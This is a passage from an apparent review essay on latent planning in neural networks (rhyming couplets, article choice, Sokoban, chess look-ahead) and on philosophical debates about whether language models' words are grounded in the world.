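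Even conventional planners meet the standard only in principle. Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126 of the 360 competition tasks within its limits on time and memory. Planners do guarantee that any plan they return is valid, and an external checker can provide the same guarantee for plans from a language model or a person. Valmeekam and colleagues are right that this guarantee matters where a wrong action is dangerous, but that is a reason to check plans before using them, whoever made them.

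#### A high rate of valid plans

This standard fits people better, but the result depends on the tasks and the pass mark. Cheng and Ling report the greatest length up to which a model solves at least 90% of puzzles. That length is 40 moves, the longest in their main test, for the three strongest models, and 10 moves for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't reach 90% even at 10 moves. The people in the Blocksworld study, with a 78% success rate, would also miss that mark on their much easier tasks. Reporting success at each length, with and without disguised names, is more informative than giving a single verdict.

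A model can achieve a high success rate by recalling plans from memory, so Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks. Their tasks were also long and disguised, so recall is not a plausible explanation for most of the successes.

#### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be a misleading guide to how it plans. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which concerns planning for robots, describes models that find a valid plan in their reasoning but fail to carry it into the final answer, and others that give a valid final plan although none appears in their reasoning. *Position* (2025), another paper from Kambhampati's group, argues against treating such text as a record of thinking at all.

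People often plan a short route without writing or saying anything, so requiring written reasoning would exclude such planning. A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence about which strategy it used. Testing for planning that a network doesn't write down requires examining its activations.

#### A model with a planner

A person with a route-finding app can reach any address, but most people would say the app planned the route. Similarly, when a language model works with a planner, whether the model can be credited with planning depends on which of the two does the searching.

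In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote formal descriptions of 41 actions, stating when each is possible and what it changes. It corrected its errors after feedback from people and checking software, and a conventional planner then used the descriptions to solve 48 tasks. GPT-4 supplied the transition function, and the planner found the action sequences. The division of labour is less clear in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), where language models wrote the rules of thumb that guide a planner's search. With rules from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the planner solved 148 of 180 tasks.

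With LLM-Modulo, the language model deserves more of the credit, because the checker may just point out errors and the model still has to produce the plan.

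## Planning as a hidden process inside a network

A driver leaving A for F may already have decided to turn south at C without telling anyone. Many interpretability researchers use "planning" for something similar in a network, a choice about later output that the network makes internally and that shapes what it prints first. A valid route is not evidence of such a choice, since a stored list can supply one. (Safety researchers have their own interest in the question, because nobody can read a plan that a model never writes down.)

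### Reading a future word, and changing it

The town has two shortest routes from A to F: "east, east, south" through C, and "south, east, east" through E. Suppose the driving program is about to print the first word of a trip through C.

The weakest evidence of planning would be a probe that reads the last word, "south", from the activations at this point. Stronger evidence would be if changing the encoded word from "south" to "east" made the printed route end in "east". That would be *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later output causes that output. But the program might then print "east, east, east", although no street leads east from C. The strongest evidence would be if the earlier words changed too, giving "south, east, east". That would be *backward planning*, in which the network selects the intermediate steps to fit the ending it has already selected.

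Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a language model is planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words it produces before it, which is called backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent Austin at once, and deleting that representation may stop it from printing "Austin" two words later. But the model would print "is" first for any capital, so this is not backward planning.

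Earlier studies often took decoding alone as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has reached 6, a probe could probably predict that 12 will come three places later, even though the model hasn't selected 12. The model needs the 6 to compute the 8, so the probe can read the 6 and add six.

They also tested a less artificial case, in which models continued a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. For Llama-3 8B, its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Most stories kept the original animal, and fewer than 10% included the other one. The activations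 the probe read evidently did little to determine the choice, which may depend partly on activations at other positions that the researchers did not change.

### Rhyming couplets

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the first line restricts the last word of the second before the model starts writing the second. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed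 as well as the end. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

Three later studies used open models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some from the Qwen-3 family.

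| Study | Evidence of an early choice | Evidence that it shapes the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature that favours one particular later word | Suppressing it removes that word, and changes the next word and at least one in between | No planning on this prompt |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Changing the features for a rhyme sound changes the rhyme | The new line suits the new rhyme better than the old line does | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
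| Maar and colleagues | Changing activations at the end of the first line changes the rhyme | The second line alone leads back to the rhyme | Both, in all models, but weaker in small ones |

Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, together with features for sounds and for compulsion (as in "had to grab"). Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised. But the same model met both their conditions on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. Features for "1" were active eight tokens before the model printed "1", when it was about to print a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of printing the comma and never specified the second element.

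Hanna and Ameisen had models write a rhyming second line for each of 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under this change, and had the altered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the line written under the change seemed to do little to prepare for the new rhyme.

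Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to change the rhyme. They averaged the activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added one and a half times the difference at a single position. For most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. To test the rest of the line, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model finish what was left. All the models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. In one example, Gemma2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

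#### Why the verdicts differ

The difference in results between Claude and Gemma-2-2B probably comes mostly from the models, since both studies used the same prompt and suppressed the features for the rhyming word. But one prompt is weak evidence. The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so even a model that often plans could fail to plan on a particular couplet.

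Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues, but both teams tested Qwen-3, so differences between models don't explain the disagreement. Their tests of backward planning measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, with the new rhyme strongly encoded there, so the model had a good source for the rhyme whatever the second line said. Slight preparation for the rhyme could easily go unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed that source, so any advantage had to come from the second line. But a few words can provide that advantage. For example, "In a golden" makes "light" likely, and a model that picked "light" three words before the end would pass.

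The two studies also count a rhyme sound as something a model can plan, while Nainani and colleagues look for a particular word. To rhyme with the first line, a model has to record how it ended, just as the counting model has to record the 6. In all 23 models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. But this may only have altered the model's record of the word it had just read, which would change the rhyme even if the model didn't use that record until it needed a rhyme.

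The larger models that Hanna and Ameisen studied seem to write most of the second line with little planning, detect that the line is nearly over, and then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Sometimes a feature for a particular word becomes active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model prints "in the night". Maar and colleagues likewise found two components of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward and mostly affect the output near the end of the line. The evidence from the open models therefore suggests that they record the rhyme sound early and do some preparation for the last word, but seldom choose that word before the line begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku did choose it that early in at least some poems. Both studies found that planning increases with model size, and current models are much more capable than any of these.

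### From "accountant" back to "an"

The clearest case of planning in a language model involves only two words. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after one completed example to show the format. The answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a" reliably, the model needs information about the noun before it produces the article.

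In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activates features for "accountant" at the word "is". These activate other features that favour "an", and the model prints "an" and then "accountant". The "accountant" features help cause the later noun (the forward part). Strengthening such features often makes the models print the word they stand for. The same features also help select the article (the backward part).

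Of the 458 descriptions, 105 needed "an". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" for more than 80% of these, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely in the cases where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in the cases where a model had failed to choose it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The models apparently print "a" by default and use the noun features mainly to override it.

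Most of the noun features' influence on the choice of article must pass through the features in between. A simpler explanation would be that the noun features affect the output directly. A network turns its final activations into probabilities by comparing them with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. If the pattern for "accountant" happened to resemble the vector for "an", strengthening it would raise the probability of "an" without the model working anything out from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, which left only this direct route. The effects were much weaker, and strengthening the noun features did harm as often as good.

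One possible objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, is less plausible for another of the paper's tasks, in which the model has to print "is" before "1" when one dog is left. The smaller models worked out the number but printed sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in questions that could be answered with nouns such as "eye" or "heart". When they changed the activations at the question mark to favour "heart", all 23 models used "an" less often and "a" more often. They measured the change in how often each article appeared, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chose the right article without help, so a small model can show the effect in the first study and still fail the test in the second.

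### Pushing boxes in Sokoban

Games allow a more demanding test because a move changes what is possible later. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and reward. Its designers gave it no separate world model to search, but agents of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, which has one.

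Bush and colleagues require a planner to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction. Another set of probes predicted whether the player would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

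The researchers then built levels with a short and a long solution. They altered the activations to encode "never" on the short route, and the direction of the long route on the square where it began. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of attempts for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes.

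Extra computation also improves the routes. The network performs three rounds of calculation per step, so making the player stand still for five steps gives it 15 more rounds. The probes' predictions of what the player would later do became more accurate over those rounds. During training, extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the point when the probes could read its routes well.

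The routes seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once, which resembles bidirectional search. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It also adapted its routes in levels where walls appeared or disappeared. These examples are the only direct evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they don't show how often it succeeds. A network that only followed local rules for repairing broken routes might behave in much the same way.

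### Looking ahead in chess

The chess evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines a network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how the network chooses a move without the search program. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version couldn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

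The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced those for one square with activations from a slightly altered position and measured how much this lowered the network's log odds for the winning first move. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in one layer lowered the log odds, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. The unrelated square with the largest effect lowered them by less than a third as much.

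The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In over 10% of the puzzles, blocking this one connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These results show that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions, but not that it compares several lines, which is what Jenner and colleagues mean by "search". *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports some evidence that the network does compare lines. In puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead to the seventh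 move, but could not say whether the network was planning or recognising sophisticated patterns.

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

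Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers biased the network toward safe play. When they altered the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Someone judging the original network by its moves would conclude that it had missed the winning line, although its activations contained at least the next step.

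### Whether one name fits both

All of this is arguably planning. In each example, something about a later step influences an earlier one, and psychologists already speak of people planning their words. Hanna and Ameisen's definition describes what the examples have in common, and the Sokoban network easily meets it.

It fits chess less well. Leela's network receives each position as a new input, so its representation of the rook move to h4 helps select the knight move but isn't kept to produce the rook move two turns later. The network has to compute that move again. It therefore does the backward part of planning without the forward part, at least if forward planning requires the stored representation itself to cause the later output.

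Bush and colleagues define planning differently, as choosing between actions by predicting their consequences. A model that prints "an accountant" doesn't have to predict what would follow from different articles, because grammar determines the article once the model has the noun. Claude had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but nobody has shown that it compared the lines each would lead to. The Sokoban network comes closer to meeting the definition, since it seems to reject routes that won't work.

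People who hear that a system plans will probably expect it to find another way when something blocks its first choice. A model's ability to choose the right article gives no reason to expect that. It may not even be good evidence about other language tasks, since Maar and colleagues found that the components that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions. "Forward and backward planning" describes the word experiments accurately. It would be clearer to keep "search" for systems that compare the consequences of different actions, as Jenner and colleagues do.

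Closing the street between C and F would help show whether the driving program searches. If it searches, it should change its encoded last move from "south" to "east" on its own, before it prints anything. A program that has only learned which endings go with which beginnings can plan forward and backward and still keep "south".

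## The view that meaning needs contact with the world

The driving program could find a new route after every closure, but its search would work just as well if the letters stood for rooms in a warehouse. The question of grounding is what makes "A" stand for the corner by the station. Many researchers think a program can't learn this link from text, because nothing in text connects the words to streets. The dispute is hard to follow because people use "grounding" in several senses.

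### Five senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses. Here is how each would apply to the word "station" in the driving program:

| Sense | What it connects the word to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | The word is about the building at A |
| Sensorimotor | Perception and action | The program links the word to camera images of the building |
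| Relational | Other words | "Station" goes with "train" and "platform" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker understands | The town also has a bus station, and the passenger and the program establish which one they mean |
| Epistemic | A source of information | The program takes the closing time from a timetable |

The communicative sense of grounding comes from psychology. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe a conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Saying the words wasn't enough to ask the question, because Barbara also had to understand it. Clark and Brennan define grounding as the joint process by which people come to believe that they have understood each other well enough for their purposes.

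Language researchers use "grounding" more loosely. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) surveyed papers from 1980 to 2020 with the term in their title or abstract, and found that the field uses it for any linking of text to data or images. In most of this work the grounding is "static", as when a system looks up the weather in a database that everyone assumes is right. It is "dynamic" when the speakers reach a shared understanding through questions and corrections. An answer "grounded in documents" is grounded in the epistemic sense, so it agrees with its source, which may be wrong.

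Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad's problem is about reference, although his solution is sensorimotor. The octopus argument, described below, concerns speakers' intentions as well as reference. People who say a robot's language is grounded usually mean sensorimotor grounding.

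### Symbols defined by other symbols

Someone with no first language could look up every entry in Harnad's Chinese dictionary and find only more Chinese. The entries may all be correct, but that wouldn't show the person what the words mean, just as the table of junctions stayed true when its letters and directions were reversed.

Harnad thinks the obvious remedy of attaching a camera to the finished system trivialises the problem, because the hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to. He remarks that if every definition in the dictionary were connected to the world in the right way, we would hardly need the words being defined.

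In Harnad's own solution, a system keeps copies of what reaches its sensors and uses them to compare one horse with another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from the definition "horse & stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Most of a vocabulary can therefore be learned from words alone, provided that the rest is learned through the senses. Harnad's practical test is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

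Harnad didn't aim this argument at neural networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same problem arises for language models, which turn words into lists of numbers and relate those lists only to one another.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case against learning meaning from text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

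M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. To understand "Open the window!" is usually to recognise that the speaker wants a particular window open.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers (call them Ruth and Sam) are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict Sam's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers Ruth in his place.

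Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to fit the conversation. Next, Ruth sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what Sam thinks. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" occurs in the same kinds of message as "mango", and that Sam often praised such messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" Ruth may be satisfied, but only because she assumes the sender knows what a coconut is. Finally, a bear chases Ruth, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect the words to bears or sticks, so it has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar question, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

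The story supports two separate claims. One is a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. This prediction now looks wrong, at least for questions like Ruth's. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly. The octopus also had less to learn from, because two people's messages may never have mentioned bears, while a language model has read many descriptions of bears and of what people can do with sticks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But that is a problem only for a system that memorises instead of generalising.

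The other claim is that the octopus's words mean nothing even when its replies are good, so better replies can't refute it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch, yet only they seem to give the messages any meaning.

#### What the argument assumes about the data

Bender and Koller assume that the training data contain only form and that the system's only task is to predict strings. They give two further examples. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does with an input, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which text goes with which photograph, has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous themselves, since their point is that the data lack what the model would need.

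Bender and Koller also accept several exceptions. A system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from examples in which people have marked how two sentences are related. Even plain code contains unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right output for a given input, and they concede that a system could learn what Java means from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. A chatbot that has also learned from captioned images, or from people's ratings of its answers, is outside the argument as they state it.

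Their evidence from children suggests a slightly different conclusion, that children need interaction more than they need something to look at. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, even though television provides pictures as well as speech. This evidence also doesn't show what other kinds of learner can do.

### What a perfect learner could get from text

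Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the point about unit tests into mathematics. Their learner never sees what an expression stands for, but it can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ (the text around it), then

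answer(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

After a finite number of questions, the learner must have a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which can't ask questions, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all strings, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at "8" and uses the position of "8" in the list as the representation. "3+5" gets the same representation because its search also stops at "8". The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the original expression.

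Learning whether two expressions are equivalent can be impossible if their values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with its own hidden number m, which may be infinite. Every program sets a number n, and the expression "leq()" is true if n is less than m. Suppose the learner asks whether "leq()" equals "True" for every n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. Then m could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the two expressions differ from n = 1,001 onwards. However many values of n the learner checks, if the answer is always yes, m could still be a larger finite number.

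This result supports the octopus argument less than it seems to. A learner that could run the programs would see the same results for every n it tried and have the same doubt, so the obstacle is finite evidence, not a lack of contact. The theorem also allows no errors. Merrill and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if n has an upper limit. With a limit of one million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

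The positive result is also limited. In the town, such a learner could discover that "A" and "the corner by the station" name the same junction without discovering where that junction is. This is relational grounding, which Harnad's dictionary already has plenty of.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that words need a connection to the world but deny that each speaker has to make that connection independently. If ants leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail isn't about anyone. Now suppose Luke, a student who has just read that sentence and knows nothing else about Peano, texts it to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. Luke's word therefore refers to Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true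 of Gödel instead.

This view, called *externalism*, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. It holds that what a word refers to depends largely on its history in a community of speakers, and sometimes on experts within it. For example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

Training text has a history of this kind. The drivers who wrote "A" in their trip records used it to refer to a real corner. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is then whether a language model belongs to the community that uses the word. They think its ordinary conversation counts in favour, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

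A critic could say that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reject demanding versions of this condition, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference, but leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that intentions may still matter, because a person can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke would have such an intention, but a language model might not.

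Mandelkern and Linzen could be right without Bender and Koller being wrong. If the octopus belongs to the castaways' community, its word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but it still couldn't pick one out from a pile of fruit. This kind of reference affects whether a model's statements can be true or false. We can infer little from it about what the model can do, and it wouldn't keep the car away from the barrier between C and F.

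### Feedback and the function of tracking facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's internal states, and not just its printed words, can be about things. They draw on theories that set two conditions for this. The state must carry information about the thing through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution or learning must also have given the state the function of carrying that information, which makes error possible. A brain cell that has the function of detecting edges makes an error if it fires when no edge is there, but smoke without fire is not an error because smoke has no such function.

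They think that text can meet the causal condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on a long chain of other people's words. (Evidence that models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours helps, in their view, but isn't enough by itself.)

The condition about function is harder to meet. Next-word training rewards a network for predicting the text, whether or not the text is true. If most trip records put the station in the wrong place, training rewards the network for repeating the mistake. Training on human feedback adds another standard, because people rank a model's answers partly by how truthful they are, and further training favours the kinds of answer they ranked highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model thereby acquires the function of producing true statements. They suggest more tentatively that a network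 trained on Othello moves could acquire the function of predicting legal moves, since the rules belong to the game and not to the notation.

The weak point is that the people ranking the answers reward what they believe. A convincing falsehood gets the same reward as a truth, so the training may equally have given the model the function of persuading people. Rewarding a model for programs that pass their tests would avoid this, because the result depends on what the computer does when it runs them. Even then, a reward for a whole answer doesn't show that any particular activations have the function of tracking coconuts.

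*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat grounded states as a possible step towards understanding, but they don't claim that models understand anything. Similarly, a cell can detect edges without knowing what an edge is.

### Cameras, bodies and tools

The view that meaning comes from experience still has defenders. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that we know what chairs are from experiencing them, not from reading about them. That experience includes touch and muscle memory, so a camera would give an AI system only part of it.

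Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match images with captions. They accept that CLIP links words to pictures, but see nothing in its training that would give it the function of representing facts. This seems too strict, because the training penalises CLIP for matching a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat, which is at least as good a standard as a rater's opinion. Captions also supply the link between text and photographs that Bender and Koller said was missing, and sorting dogs from cats is part of what Harnad's test requires.

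Their robot example is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body doesn't help connect the model's word "apple" to apples. But they accept that an agent in a simulated room refers to an object in its virtual world when it looks at an unfamiliar object, receives the text "This is a dax", and later earns a reward for picking up the dax on request.

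A system may also need to connect individual words to the world. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp cups but rarely encountered the word "lift" in training could fail when someone tells it to lift a cup, however good its cameras and arm are.

Whether tools help give a model contact with what a word refers to depends on the word. Bender and Koller allow that people can talk about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. A programming agent that deletes a file and then gets an error when it tries to open it is dealing with what "file" refers to. If the same agent searches the web for coconuts, it mostly gets more text. By the standard that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to SayCan, it also matters whether the model learns from the results.

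Cameras and tools don't by themselves reveal a speaker's intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning. If a passenger asks for "the station" in a town that has two, a program that recognises both buildings on sight still needs more information to determine which one the passenger means.

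## The view that matching structure is enough

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a system's states are about the world because relations among the states match relations among things, as the spacing of dots on a map matches the spacing of towns. A network could learn such relations from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

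### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer the octopus argument by denying that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although they can't point to either. They also understand "postage stamp", but a stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody has considered all these cases, so knowing the word can't consist in knowing which things it applies to. People know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and put it on a letter to have the letter delivered. These links to payment, letters and delivery make up the word's *conceptual role*.

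Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such roles because people's concepts shaped the text, just as someone can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Learning that water is H₂O enriched a concept people already had, and Piantadosi and Hill expect cameras to enrich a language model's concepts in the same way.

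The argument is convincing for "justice" but less so for "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill also hold that the right relations let you determine what a word refers to. A person who can already recognise a letter and a payment can do this. But a network trained only on text links "letter" and "payment" only to more words, as in Harnad's dictionary.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers the argument that language models can't think because thinking requires senses and they have none. He asks us to imagine a *pure thinker*, an AI system with no senses, mental images or inputs of any kind, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he takes that as a reason to think it possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out.

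One candidate is the claim that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two". Another is that all thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's surroundings, which he also finds plausible only for some thoughts. He admits that thought and sensing may be connected in a way no one has discovered yet, and he doesn't claim that language models think.

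A pure thinker's thoughts about the outside world would be largely structural, such as "there are quantities related by these laws". It couldn't fully grasp "red" or think about Barack Obama in particular. Being able to read would help it think about Obama, because the name has a history that leads back to him, but it still wouldn't fully grasp "red".

Chalmers gives structure a smaller role than Piantadosi and Hill do. He describes two physically identical language users, one on Earth and one on a planet where the liquid called "water" is a different chemical. Each uses the word to refer to the local liquid, although their internal relations are the same. Internal structure therefore doesn't settle which liquid a thought is about, though it may be enough for thoughts about numbers.

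### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether relations among colour words match relations among colours. For each pair of 18 common English colour terms, they compared the similarity of the terms in a language model's activations with the similarity of the colours themselves in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

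The two tables use different scales, so the researchers compared only the order of the entries, using Kendall's τ. If both tables put red closer to orange than to blue, that comparison counts as an agreement. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A score of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no relation. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 0.24 at its best layer when the words appeared in sentences such as "the skirt is red", so about 62% of comparisons agreed. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the terms, the correlations that remained were not statistically significant.

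Larger versions of BERT did better, with the smallest scoring 0.08. But fastText, a set of static word vectors, scored 0.23. BERT's layers averaged 0.19, so its small lead over fastText depends on picking the best layer. As with places and dates, word associations contain much of the structure. A linear map from activations to colour coordinates gave a stronger match, with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText.

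Yildirim and Paul find correlations of about 0.2 underwhelming, because colour space is simple and people often write about colour. They expected better models to match more closely.

### Directions from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model that is shown what a few words stand for can work out the rest. They gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1 from the centre. For example, after seeing grids for north, east and northeast, the model had to label grids for south and west. For colours, it received the numerical codes of 63 colours, including the primary and secondary ones, and had to name others.

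The model might have seen such grids and codes in training. The researchers therefore also rotated each domain, so that "north" might label the east side throughout while the relations among directions stayed the same. In a further version they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations. The table gives the share of correct first answers for words that were not among the examples:

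| Words | Guessing a word of the right kind | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on | 16% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | under 1% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

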